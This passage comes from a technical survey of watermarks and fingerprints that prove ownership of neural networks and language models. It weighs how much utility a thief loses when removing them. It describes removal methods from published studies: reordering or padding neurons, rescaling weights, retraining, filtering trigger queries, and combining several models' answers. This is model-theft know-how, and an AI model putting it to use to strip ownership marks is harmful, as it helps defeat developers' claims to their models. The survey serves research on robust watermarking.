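|---|---|---|---|---|
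| Before the swap | 2, −1, 3, 1 | 5, 1 | 9 | 1011 |
| After the swap | 3, 1, 2, −1 | 1, 5 | 9 | 1110 |

Only two of the four bits still match, as many as would match on average in an unrelated network. The neurons in a layer of 64 can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, all of which give the same outputs. The thief can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, which changes the stored numbers but not the function.

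Lukas and colleagues tested random reordering against their eleven schemes. Only Deepsigns failed, because its key expects the hidden neurons' values in a fixed order. Because reordering takes almost no computation and loses no accuracy, they also applied it alongside every attack that alters the inputs, so Deepsigns failed against that whole category too.

Uchida and colleagues' scheme survived reordering because it averages the marked layer's filters, and their order does not affect the average. But each entry in that average corresponds to a neuron in the previous layer, and reordering the previous layer would shuffle the entries. So whether a scheme survives may depend on which layers the thief reorders. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) treats reordering as a threat to white-box marks in general and proposes aligning the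 neurons as a defence.

### Adding neurons that do nothing

A thief can also change the network's shape. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues add "dummy neurons", which leave the output unchanged for every input. The simplest kind has an outgoing weight of zero, but it is easy to spot. Less conspicuous versions use groups of neurons whose contributions cancel, or replace one neuron with two that together make the same contribution.

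Yan and colleagues tested this on nine white-box schemes. The extra neurons often changed the size of the layer that the owner's key was made for, so the watermark check could not run. To give the owners a fair chance, Yan and colleagues added a repair step that restored the message to its expected length. About half the bits were still wrong, as they would be in an unrelated model.

| Scheme | Model and score, unchanged by the attack | Wrong bits after the attack |
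|---|---|---|
| Greedy Residuals | Caltech-256 classifier, 55.05% accuracy | 57.57% |
| Deepsigns | CIFAR-10 classifier, 89.94% accuracy | 47.59% |
| DeepIPR | CIFAR-100 classifier, 67.94% accuracy | 51.25% |
| IPR-IC | Caption writer, 72.06 on a text-similarity score | 52.60% to 56.95% |

The attack needs no data, training or knowledge of the scheme. Under Lukas and colleagues' rule, it counts as a successful removal at every utility limit. But the information in the original weights remains, and the owner may be able to recover it. Yan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that merges neurons with proportional incoming weights and deletes those that contribute nothing. It eliminated the dummy neurons, but 52% to 62% of the message bits were still wrong because the owner did not know how the thief had rescaled the remaining weights. Yan and colleagues conclude that an owner could restore both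 order and scale by comparing the suspect model with the original marked model.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, report fully recovering the watermarks. Their method feeds test inputs to the suspect model, finds neurons with redundant responses, merges or removes them, and adjusts every later layer that used them. They tested it on the same nine schemes, with four network designs and five variants of the attack. Before recovery, 38% to 63% of the message matched. Recovery restored the original match in all 180 combinations, usually in well under a minute, without changing accuracy. They used only MNIST digits, arguing that the attack concerns the network's structure and not its data.

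These successes depend on a comparison with the owner's clean model. Jiang and colleagues count a recovery as certain if the marked weights equal the clean ones after reordering and rescaling. They also report a fallback score for cases where that comparison is unavailable or fails. For eight of the nine schemes, the fallback score lies between 0.33 and 0.61, around the 0.5 expected by chance. The exception is RIGA, which reads its message with a trained network and scores 0.90 or above. Jiang and colleagues state that their method does not require the original model, but these scores suggest that, for most schemes, reading the mark does require it.

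An owner will normally have kept the original model, so this condition is not hard to meet in a lawsuit. But needing the original weakens the case for the watermark, because someone who can show that a suspect's weights equal their own after reordering and rescaling has strong evidence of copying without reading any message. The message may still help settle who copied whom. In robustness studies, whether such an attack succeeds depends on whether the owner may consult the original model, not on the utility limit.

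None of these changes affects a trigger set, so an owner can use both kinds of mark, gathering evidence by querying the model with triggers and confirming it from the weights.

### Exact obfuscation and program watermarks

Ordinary software has a similar problem. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to analyse. Barak and colleagues argue that a strong enough obfuscator rules out any watermark that leaves a program's function exactly intact. Their argument assumes that if two programs of equal length compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

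Let P be an unmarked program and P̂ the marked version, with identical outputs. The thief runs P̂ through the obfuscator. The owner's check is an efficient test, so it must give practically the same result on the obfuscated P̂ as on the obfuscated P. Since P never had a mark, a check that avoids false positives must find no mark in the obfuscated P. It must then find none in the thief's program either, and that program has lost no utility.

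Yan and colleagues' method is far weaker than the obfuscator in this argument, because an owner with the original model can undo it. Even so, a random reordering of the neurons would erase a mark that consisted only of their order.

If marking may change a few outputs, P and P̂ compute different functions, and the obfuscator's guarantee no longer applies. The owner can then put the mark in the outputs that differ, as with a trigger set. This makes a watermark possible, but removing it need not make the model less useful. A copy of Adi and colleagues' classifier that gave ordinary answers to the 100 secret images, and the same answers as before to everything else, would be unmarked and just as useful. The owner relies on the thief not finding those images. To ensure that removal makes the model less useful even when the thief suspects what the images look like, the owner has to connect the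 secret answers to the ordinary ones.

### Entangled watermarks

In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020), Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that networks learn ordinary triggers separately from their main task. In a small digit classifier with 32 hidden neurons, pictures with a white square in the corner activated different and fewer neurons than ordinary digits did. A thief who copies such a model with ordinary pictures never activates the trigger neurons, so the copy does not learn the secret labels.

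Their scheme, EWE, trains the network to represent trigger pictures and ordinary pictures of the target class in the same way. It measures how well two groups of points are separated with

SNNL = −(1/N) Σ_i log( Σ_j e^(−|x_i − x_j|²/T) / Σ_k e^(−|x_i − x_k|²/T) )

Here x_i is the network's internal representation of picture i, j runs over the other pictures in the same group, k runs over all other pictures, and T sets how much short distances count. If each group forms its own cluster, the fraction is close to one and the SNNL is close to zero. If the groups overlap, the SNNL is larger. On batches containing triggers, training minimises the ordinary error minus κ times the SNNL summed over the layers, which rewards overlap. A larger κ strengthens the mark but lowers accuracy.

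Jia and colleagues compared EWE with an ordinary trigger set. They copied each marked model by training a new network on the labels the marked model gave its own training data. The last two columns give the share of secret labels that the copy reproduced, beyond what an unmarked model would.

| Task | Owner's accuracy, ordinary mark | Owner's accuracy, EWE | Ordinary mark in copy | EWE mark in copy |
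|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 90.48% | 90.31% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Fashion MNIST, deeper network | 91.64% | 88.33% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken commands | 98.11% | 97.50% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 85.41% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.11% | 53.85% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The owner loses 0.81 points on average by entangling the mark, but 3.3 points with the deeper clothing classifier. Even on CIFAR-10, where the result is weakest, the owner can claim the copy with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries.

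Entangling the watermark does not make the thief's copy any worse. On CIFAR-10, the copy of the EWE model scored 3.6 points below its original, and the copy of the model with the ordinary mark scored 4.2 points below its original. On CIFAR-100 the losses were 6.2 and 6.7 points, so both copies would exceed a five-point limit on accuracy loss. EWE makes the mark survive copying, and the thief loses extra accuracy only when trying to remove it.

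The accuracy lost in removing a mark varies greatly with the method. When Jia and colleagues pruned the copy's least active neurons, the mark fell below 20% only after accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points, a loss beyond any plausible limit. But when they continued training the copy after pruning, the mark fell to around 20% before accuracy suffered. At that level the owner could still claim the model, though only narrowly. The 40-point loss therefore reflects a crude attack, and a thief with some data to train on can use a better one.

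The success of another attack depends on the utility limit. The thief leaves the copy unchanged but refuses to give normal answers to inputs that look unusual. On Fashion MNIST, one such filter caught 99.9% of the trigger pictures but lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, because it also caught ordinary pictures. Another caught 92.8% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Both attacks fail if the limit is a loss of five points, but would presumably succeed if it were ten points or if the thief had to keep 90% of the accuracy.

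The mark also depends on secrecy, because a thief who knows the trigger and the settings can remove it, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested a thief who knows everything except which two classes the owner entangled, and who trains a copy to separate a guessed pair. On Fashion MNIST, the mark fell from 48.8% to 22.8% after a wrong guess and to 6.3% after a right one. Jia and colleagues consider training a model for each of the 90 ordered pairs in a ten-class model too expensive to be worth the theft, and a thousand-class model has 999,000 pairs.

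### How another network escapes the entangled mark

The later tests by Lukas and colleagues support part of the original claim. EWE's watermark survived when the thief trained a copy from scratch using a network of the same design, but not when the thief used transfer learning, which lowered the copy's accuracy on ImageNet by about three points.

Jia and colleagues had also tested transfer learning. They took a copy that carried the mark and trained it for a new task, moving from German to American traffic signs. The mark survived, fading only at learning rates so high that the network also lost what it had learned before. Lukas and colleagues did the reverse, taking an outside network and teaching it the stolen model's task.

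Lukas and colleagues suggest that EWE stores its mark in low-level features, the simple patterns that a network's early layers detect. An outside network already has its own low-level features, so it does not need to learn the source model's. If this is right, EWE entangles the mark with only one way of recognising the pictures. Damaging the marked features harms a network that depends on them, but another network can do the task with different features.

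Jia and colleagues also found that entangling is harder in deeper networks and on tasks with more classes, and they leave open how to use it on complex tasks without a large loss of accuracy. Training with the mark takes 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, which is a greater burden for the developer of a large language model than for the owner of a small classifier.

### The direction of a language model's weights

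HuRef, a fingerprint for language models by Zeng and colleagues, does not require the owner to add anything. It starts from the idea that a model's weights, written as one long list, point in a direction in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. As *ImF* (2025) explains, this direction stays stable after pretraining, the long initial training on general text. The usual measure of how closely two lists v and w point the same way is their cosine similarity:

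cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and, in a space with many dimensions, close to 0 if they are unrelated. If ordinary fine-tuning leaves the cosine near 1, an owner can use it to recognise the base model after later changes.

Function-preserving changes would defeat the plain version of this check. The weights of the two-neuron network are (2, −1, 3, 1, 5, 1) before the swap and (3, 1, 2, −1, 1, 5) after it. Their cosine similarity is 20/41, or about 0.49, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

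HuRef therefore compares terms that such changes do not affect. According to Xu and colleagues, it derives these terms from the attention parts of the model, which relate the words of a text to one another, and from its feed-forward layers. For example, suppose that part of a model depends only on the product of two weights, 2 and 3. A thief could replace them with 20 and 0.3 without changing the function. Both weights would look different, but their product would still be 6. HuRef then turns the terms into a picture that people can compare by eye, and uses a cryptographic proof to show that the picture comes from the model.

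A determined thief might still change the direction of a model's weights even if it is stable under ordinary training. Zeng and colleagues address this possibility by continuing to train a model with an added penalty that pushes its weights away from their original direction, and they report that the model deteriorates. This supports the view that changing the direction makes the model less useful, though another form of training might do so with less damage.

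The test also does not cover a thief who trains a copy from a different starting point, since the copy would not be expected to share the original direction. HuRef may still rule out the forms of theft that take less compute, in which the thief edits the stolen weights.

Xu and colleagues also describe a fingerprint based on how widely the weights in each attention matrix spread around their average. This spread remains stable during training, but a thief can change it deliberately. In standard attention, doubling one matrix and halving its partner changes the spread of both without changing the model's answers. An owner would have to correct for such rescaling before trusting a comparison of fingerprints.

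### A proof that limits what the thief knows

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, write the acceptable loss into their definition of security. The owner turns an original model x into a marked model and gives it to the thief, who produces x′. The thief wins if the check on x′ fails and

L(x, x′) ≤ ℓ

where L measures the quality lost relative to the original and ℓ is the utility limit. The mark is unremovable if every efficient thief has only a negligible chance of winning. Lukas and colleagues' formal game lacks such a condition. The baseline also differs from theirs, because Christ and colleagues measure the loss from the unmarked model.

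Just before a language model chooses the next word fragment, it adds a fixed number, called a bias, to the score of each possible fragment. To mark the model, the owner adds a small random amount to each bias, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation ε. The list of these additions, Δ, is the secret key. If the owner has the suspect model's weights, they subtract the original biases from the suspect's and check whether the difference lines up with Δ. If they have only text, they can add up the entries of Δ for the distinct fragments in it. A marked model produces fragments with positive entries more often, so the sum tends to be high. About 300 fragments are enough if the text is varied.

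The proof relies on the thief not knowing the direction of Δ. With n possible fragments, the mark moves the biases a distance of about ε√n. A step of length s in a direction unrelated to Δ typically moves them only about s/√n along Δ, forward or backward. To undo the mark this way, s/√n must reach about ε√n, so s must be about εn, which is roughly √n times the length of the step that embedded the mark. For 50,000 fragments, √n is about 224, though the exact theorem divides this factor by a logarithmic term.

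The result assumes that the thief has no better guess at the original than the marked model itself, and that the thief's uncertainty is spread evenly in all directions. A thief who finds an earlier, unmarked release could copy its biases back and lose nothing. Christ and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, because a thief who knows enough about good text could train a new model and ignore the marked one. They cite earlier work showing that a strong enough adversary can remove any watermark from a language model.

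For marks detected from text, the proof is also limited to thieves who alter only the last-layer biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that a thief who succeeded by changing other weights could learn how to succeed with the biases alone, but they leave a formal extension to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer.

The proof also defines quality as the distance between two lists of biases, which is a poor stand-in for the quality of text. If a thief adds the same number to all 50,000 biases, every fragment's score rises equally, so the probabilities do not change and the model writes as before. Yet by the proof's measure, the thief can make the model's quality arbitrarily low. This would not hide the mark in the text. But the check on the weights, as Christ and colleagues define it, also rejects models too far from the marked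 one, so a large uniform shift would defeat that check without making the text worse. The owner could fix the check by subtracting the average shift first.

In experiments on two of Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, Christ and colleagues used another language model to grade the text. The strongest attack they tried, which randomly perturbed the model's weights, had to lower the grade to 0 out of 100 before the detection rate fell to 50%. That loss of quality is far beyond any reasonable utility limit. Unlike the theorem, this result concerns the quality of the text itself. But random perturbation is close to the blind search that the proof assumes. A thief who retrained the model on good text from elsewhere would be a harder test, because the thief would have information about which changes preserve quality.

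### A certified distance is not a certified loss

Bansal and colleagues (2022) offer a different kind of guarantee, a certified watermark. The certificate gives a distance R and ensures that no change to the weights shorter than R can remove the mark. If w is the list of weights in the source model and w′ the list in the thief's, it covers every thief's model with

|w − w′| ≤ R

An owner who is worried about useful stolen copies needs a guarantee for a different set, every model with

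acc(w) − acc(w′) ≤ L

where L is the utility limit.

The two-neuron network shows how weakly these sets are related. Swapping its neurons leaves its outputs unchanged but moves the list of weights by √42, or 6.48. Setting all six weights to zero destroys the network but moves the list by only √41, or 6.40. A certificate with a radius of 6.45 would therefore cover the zeroed network, which is useless to a thief, but not the swapped one.

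If the proof is correct, no later attack can refute a certificate of this kind, because it covers only attacks that move the weights by no more than R. For the same reason, the certificate cannot establish that a scheme is robust in Lukas and colleagues' sense. A copy trained from scratch will usually lie far outside the radius, and for a surrogate with extra neurons the distance is not defined, since the two lists of weights have different lengths. The certificate is most useful against modest fine-tuning, where an owner can measure how far the weights typically move and compare that distance with R.

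An owner who measures how much accuracy the model loses when its weights move by R in random directions may overestimate the thief's loss, because a thief can choose the direction. Networks have many directions in which the weights can move a long way with little effect on accuracy, and fine-tuning on good data tends to move the weights in those directions.

A certificate stated directly in terms of utility could not hold against every thief. The models within L points of the source include some that others trained independently on similar data, and a fair check must not flag those. Any proof that removing the watermark reduces utility must therefore restrict the thief in some other way. Adi and colleagues limit the thief's computing time and Christ and colleagues limit the thief's knowledge of the original model, so neither guarantee covers a thief who exceeds its limit.

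## How language-model studies measure what the thief keeps

Many fingerprints for language models are secret questions with unusual answers. If a stolen model runs as an online service, the owner can check for the fingerprint by querying it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), measuring how well a thief could hide such fingerprints and how much utility the thief would lose.

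### Four benchmarks and one average

Nasery and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, most of them carrying 16 or 128 fingerprints each. They assume the thief knows how the scheme works but not the secret questions, and has no equally good model to run instead. The attack success rate is the share of the owner's questions whose answers no longer pass the check.

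They measure utility on four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, GPQA-Diamond of difficult science questions, and TriviaQA of factual questions with short answers. If s₁ to s₄ are a model's scores without the attack and s′₁ to s′₄ its scores under attack, then

Normalized utility = (s′₁ + s′₂ + s′₃ + s′₄) / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

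All eight scores come from the base model, which has no fingerprints. This separates the harm done by the attack from any harm caused by the fingerprinting. But the success rate comes from the fingerprinted model, so using both together relies on the attack harming the two models equally. Any harm from the fingerprinting also affects the thief's actual service.

The average can hide a large loss on one benchmark. Suppose a model scores 70, 60, 30 and 40% on the four tests, in the order above. A 5% loss of normalized utility means the total falls from 200 to 190. That whole drop could come from TriviaQA falling from 40 to 30%, in which case the service would lose a quarter of its correct factual answers. If GPQA-Diamond instead fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, normalized utility would drop by only 2.5%. Sampling error alone can also shift the GPQA-Diamond score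 by several points.

Nasery and colleagues also report each benchmark separately. Larger models lost less performance, and TriviaQA was the most sensitive benchmark. The attacks that hide trained fingerprints by altering answers change only the opening, fewer than 16 word fragments. A model can recover from an odd first sentence when it reasons through a mathematics problem, but not when the answer is a single word.

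### Which results meet a 5% limit

The last column multiplies the number of fingerprints by the share that survived, to show roughly how many the owner could still verify.

| Scheme | What counts as a match | Fingerprints | Share evaded | Utility lost | Matches left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | Expected answer | 128 | 100% | None or almost none | 0 |
| Instructional Fingerprints | Key word anywhere | 16 | 100% | Under 5% | 0 |
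| Perinucleus | Answer anywhere | 16 | 100% | Under 5% | 0 |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Answer anywhere | 16 | 100% | About 5% | 0 |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Over 0.9 on a text-overlap score | 16 | 100% | Under 10% | 0 |
| Chain & Hash | Answer anywhere | 128 | 95% | Under 6% | About 6 |
| FPEdit | Answer anywhere | 16 | About 90% | About 10% | 1 or 2 |
| EditMF, Llama model | Key word in any of four attempts | 16 | About 70% | Very little | About 5 |
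| Domain-specific watermarks | Statistical test on the text | 100 queries | 65% | About 8% | About 35 |

A 5% limit on utility loss would rule out the attacks on FPEdit and domain-specific watermarks. It would also rule out the overlap result for Implicit Fingerprints if the loss there is close to 10%. The Chain & Hash result and the other Implicit Fingerprints result are too close to the limit to classify from the rounded figures. Under the 90% rule of Choi and colleagues, all of these attacks would keep enough utility, though the attack on FPEdit would be borderline.

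Normalized utility is a relative measure, so the five-percentage-point limit of Lukas and colleagues would allow a 10% loss if the average score without an attack is 50%, but only about a 7% loss if the average is 70%. In the latter case, the attack on FPEdit would fail.

Nasery and colleagues claim in their abstract to bypass authentication "completely" for ten schemes, but their figure for domain-specific watermarks is 65%. Their summary table also lists 100% for Chain & Hash and FPEdit, although they report lower rates when the owner matches answers more loosely.

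### How looser matching raises the thief's loss

Suppose the secret answer is "heron". Under the strictest rule, the fingerprint is verified only if the model's answer begins with that word. A looser rule also accepts "The bird is a heron". If the expected answer is a whole sentence, the owner can look for one key word from it or measure how much the model's wording overlaps with it.

An attack that changes only the first word defeats the strictest rule but may leave the secret answer later in the sentence. One simple attack on Instructional Fingerprints evaded 80% of checks under the strict rule and 38% under the key-word rule. To defeat the looser rule, the thief has to alter more of each answer, which also harms ordinary answers. Evading the overlap check on Implicit Fingerprints could reduce utility almost twice as much as evading the exact-text check. For FPEdit, the utility loss rose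 from almost nothing to about 10% when the owner accepted the answer anywhere in the text, and one or two fingerprints still survived.

Selective attacks reduce this loss. A model trained to give a secret answer usually assigns it a much higher probability than its ordinary answers, so the thief can change only the answers with unusually high probability. This worked less well against FPEdit, whose fingerprints do not raise the probability as much.

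An owner could also read more of each answer. In most of these tests the owner read only 24 word fragments, and the attack stopped altering the text before the sixteenth. Nasery and colleagues observed that a suppressed answer sometimes reappears later in a longer response. Reading 200 fragments might therefore recover some fingerprints, and the thief would have to change more text to prevent this.

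But loose matching makes false accusations more likely. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) uses a cryptographic hash to assign each secret question one of 256 possible answers. These answers include "Sure" and "Absolutely", which many unrelated models might use somewhere in a long reply. Russinovich and colleagues accept a reply only if it begins with the expected words. An owner who adopts a looser rule has to remeasure how often unrelated models match. *Towards Secure Model Sharing with Approximate Fingerprints* proposes designing both the fingerprint and its check to allow approximate matches from the start.

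### How many surviving fingerprints support a claim

An attack's success rate per query does not show whether the owner can still claim the model. If 90% of 16 fingerprints fail, one or two still verify, which may be enough for the owner. A study therefore has to report how many matches the owner requires and how often an unrelated model would reach that number by chance.

Russinovich and colleagues ask ten questions and claim the model if at least two answers match. They assume that an unrelated model gives any one secret answer with a probability of at most 0.001, based on tests of models before fingerprinting. The probability of at least two chance matches is then

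1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. The same calculation gives the number of matches an owner needs with more fingerprints or a different rate of false claims. The thief has to leave the owner with fewer matches than that.

| Fingerprints | Matches needed at 5% false claims | Share the thief must suppress | Matches needed at one in a million | Share the thief must suppress |
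|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 3 | 80% |
| 16 | 1 | 100% | 3 | 88% |
| 128 | 2 | 99% | 5 | 97% |

When the limit is one false claim in a million, the attack on FPEdit succeeds because the owner has only one or two matches and needs three. The attack on Chain & Hash fails under this limit, despite its higher success rate of 95%, because about six of the 128 fingerprints still verify. The chance that an unrelated model would match six or more is about five in a billion. If loose matching raised the chance of each match from 0.001 to 0.01, the chance of six or more would rise to 0.2%, which is low enough for the 5% limit but not for the one-in-a-million limit.

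Domain-specific watermarks survive even more clearly. These train the model to favour certain word sequences when it answers questions on one subject, such as medicine. After the attack, about 35 of 100 answers still passed a test that unmarked text should pass only 1% of the time. Nasery and colleagues consider the scheme more secure than fingerprints that rely on memorised answers, and note that an owner could combine several queries. The owner therefore still has a strong claim despite the attack's 65% success rate, and the thief has lost 8% of the model's utility.

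Russinovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an attack in which another language model rewords every answer from the stolen one. Two of ten fingerprints survived, an attack success rate of 80%, but two were still enough to meet their rule for a claim. They would not be enough under a stricter rule that allowed one false claim in a million. The researchers add that heavy rewording can lower quality, and that a thief with a good enough rewording model could use it instead of the stolen one.

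The required number of matches also depends on whether the owner relies on measurements or on a guarantee. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, introduced the Perinucleus scheme, which chooses each secret answer at random from *k* plausible but unlikely words. They prove that if an owner with M fingerprints claims a model only when more than m answers match, the rate of false claims is at most

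exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With 16 fingerprints and the study's setting of k = 3, keeping this bound below 5% requires 12 matches, so a thief would have to suppress only five. In the original model, however, the secret answers' probability averaged 0.014. If unrelated models match at that rate, two matches are enough and the thief must suppress 15. Using more fingerprints narrows this gap. With 1,024, the proven rule requires only about 37% to match. In the same study, a model with 8 billion weights held 24,576 fingerprints with little loss of utility.

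When a service chooses words partly at random, a hidden answer may not appear until the tenth attempt. Russinovich and colleagues therefore also report how many attempts the owner needs for a 99% chance of two different matches, and treat a model that needs over 1,000 as effectively unmarked. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unrelated model will match by chance. If each attempt matches with a probability of 0.001 and the owner asks all ten questions 100 times, an unrelated model has about a 25% chance of matching at least two. The owner therefore has to fix both the number of attempts and the required number of matches before testing.

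All these calculations treat chance matches as independent. This is doubtful when many questions share one secret answer, since a model that tends to give that answer could match them all. Sharing an answer also helps the thief, who can hide every fingerprint by blocking it. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) looks for the owner's signature across many natural-looking answers instead of making decisions on single queries.

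### What customers lose when a service filters questions

The three schemes in the first row of the results table search for strings that provoke a particular answer. The strings look like gibberish, so a service can hide all or nearly all of the fingerprints by refusing them. This filtering hardly lowered scores on the four benchmarks. The filters that Jia and colleagues tested against EWE reduced performance far more, because EWE's trigger pictures looked more like ordinary ones.

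Benchmarks are a weak test of such a filter because they consist mostly of well-written questions, while customers also paste in code, error messages, web addresses and mixtures of languages. Nasery and colleagues partly address this by comparing the fingerprints of one scheme, RoFL, with real conversations from the WildChat collection, and find that the filter separates them almost perfectly. However, normalized utility does not include that result. A filter could refuse 1% of customers' legitimate requests and still have a normalized utility of 100% if no benchmark question resembled those requests. Studies of filtering should therefore report the share of real requests refused, preferably for each group of customers, since programmers might account for most of the refusals.

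Owners can respond by using ordinary-looking questions. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes that the thief filters abnormal inputs, so it requires questions statistically close to natural text. Such questions may be less reliable. When Russinovich and colleagues gave their models instructions that changed the style of every answer, random strings kept over 99% of their strength as fingerprints, while natural questions kept 83% on average. One of those instructions was to answer only questions about the weather. A thief who wanted to keep customers would not use it, so surviving it adds little to a scheme's robustness.

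### Other tests of utility after removal

Two other removal studies state in advance what the thief must keep, but they use different tests and baselines. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retrains the stolen model, while *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and combines the answers of several models.

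| Study | Utility tests | Baseline | Utility required | Fingerprints suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | Four benchmarks | Base model without fingerprints | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perplexity, SuperGLUE, SciQ and others | Fingerprinted model | Over 90% of accuracy | All |
| Fu and colleagues | Six short-answer benchmarks | Best single model in the group | No loss | All |

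Zhang and colleagues also limit the thief to 10% of the original training cost. Their attack suppressed every fingerprint in all nine combinations of three models and three schemes, using fewer than 1,000 training examples. Their main measure of utility is perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next word fragment in a text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely options.

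Removing Instructional Fingerprints raised perplexity from 4.80 to 7.31 in a Llama 2 model and from 4.26 to 9.10 in AmberChat. AmberChat's perplexity more than doubled, although Zhang and colleagues say the final values closely approach the earlier ones. Removing the other two schemes lowered perplexity, in one case from 9.31 to 4.48. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fingerprinting had overfitted those models. If they are right, removal counts as an improvement over the fingerprinted model because the owner's fingerprinting had made the model worse.

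One of these schemes, UTF, which builds its fingerprints from rarely trained word fragments, looks less favourable when measured by accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report five further scores for a Mistral model. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, OpenBookQA tests elementary science, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | Before removal | After removal | Share kept |
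|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 48.1% | 40.3% | 84% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 43.3% | 41.6% | 96% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 44.8% | 39.7% | 89% |
| OpenBookQA | 46.8% | 42.4% | 91% |
| LAMBADA | 69.5% | 63.4% | 91% |
| Average | 50.5% | 45.5% | 90% |

The unrounded average is 90.06% of the earlier score, so the removal barely meets Zhang and colleagues' own limit, but the average loss of 5.02 points slightly exceeds the limit set by Lukas and colleagues. Each ANLI question has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%. In round 1, the model's advantage over guessing fell by more than half, from about 15 points to 7.

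Retraining on 1,000 clean examples instead of 600 raised the share kept from 89.6% to 91.2% on the four tests other than LAMBADA. Judged on those tests alone, the 400 extra examples would turn a failed removal into a successful one. A utility result for this kind of attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much retraining was done.

Fu and colleagues test an attack that resembles the voting among stolen models that Boenisch described. Each of their models carries its own fingerprints. One version of the attack suppressed all ten of the main model's fingerprints in every combination in the main experiment. The other version left five of the ten in one case, enough for a claim under Russinovich and colleagues' two-match rule. In other cases it left one, which would not support a claim under that rule but still falls short of the complete suppression that Fu and colleagues require.

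The no-loss requirement is less strict than it sounds because loss is measured against models the thief already has. The main experiment combined each stolen model with two of the best performers, so the resulting service could score well even if the stolen model contributed little. To show how much the stolen model added, a study would have to compare all three models with the other two alone. Running three models also takes roughly three times the computation of running one, which accuracy does not reflect.

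One advantage of comparing the service with the best single model is that damage from fingerprinting doesn't distort the baseline. A Llama 3.1 model averaged about 58% on the benchmarks with either of two fingerprinting schemes, but only 24.9% with a third, Implicit Fingerprints. Combining that weakened model with almost any better one would improve on its score, so using it as the baseline would make success too easy.

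*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports utility at several attack strengths instead of setting a utility limit. Its fingerprint measures how similarly two models process the owner's private test inputs, and the owner claims a match if the similarity is above 0.5. The thief trains the model to lower the similarity while preserving its ability to predict text. Similarity approached −1 on the thief's own test inputs but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's inputs in every attack. In a Falcon model, raising the attack strength from 5 to 10 substantially damaged performance and brought little further evasion. No utility limit would change the verdict on these attacks, because the owner could still claim a match after each one.

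A large loss of utility is weaker evidence of what a thief would have to give up when the attack was not designed to avoid that loss. *SELF* (2025) reports that a fingerprint derived from the weights survived fine-tuning that had already degraded the model badly. The paper's tests of attacks aimed at the fingerprint are better evidence, and those attacks caused substantial loss of utility with little effect on the fingerprint.

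### Tool use, long reasoning and agents

None of the three removal studies in the comparison table tests whether a stolen model can still work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running programs, searching or editing files. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested chat models rather than ones that use tools or reason at length. The answers in Fu and colleagues' main experiment were at most 50 tokens (word fragments) long. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity and used tests with short answers.

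Newer fingerprinting papers also rely on conventional benchmarks. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tests of reading comprehension, logical reasoning and general knowledge to measure the effect of adding fingerprints, not of removing them. *From Bits to Beliefs* reports that average benchmark accuracy fell by at most 0.02 after marking. Neither paper's results show how a thief's removal attack would affect an agent.

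Small losses can accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task takes an agent 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and an attack lowers the success rate of each step from 99% to 98.5%. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task falls from 37% to 22%, so the thief's agent completes about 40% fewer tasks. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes would lose less.

Attacks that alter the opening of each answer could be particularly harmful on agent tasks. A long essay has one opening, but an agent that makes 100 short tool calls has 100, and a wrong word in a command can make it fail. If the attack alters only suspiciously confident answers, it might do little harm, or it might do much more, because a competent agent is often confident about the exact form of a command. The four-benchmark average cannot show which is true. A study could test this by running the same agent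 tasks with and without the attack and reporting the share completed, along with the number of fingerprints that still verify.

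## Which limit fits a small classifier and which a frontier language model

The utility loss a thief will tolerate depends on the model the thief would otherwise use. Someone who could train a comparable classifier in an afternoon gains nothing from a damaged stolen one, while someone with no other way to get such a model might accept heavy damage. An evaluator can therefore base the utility limit on the thief's alternatives instead of fixing it by convention at five points or 90%.

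### The thief's choice as an inequality

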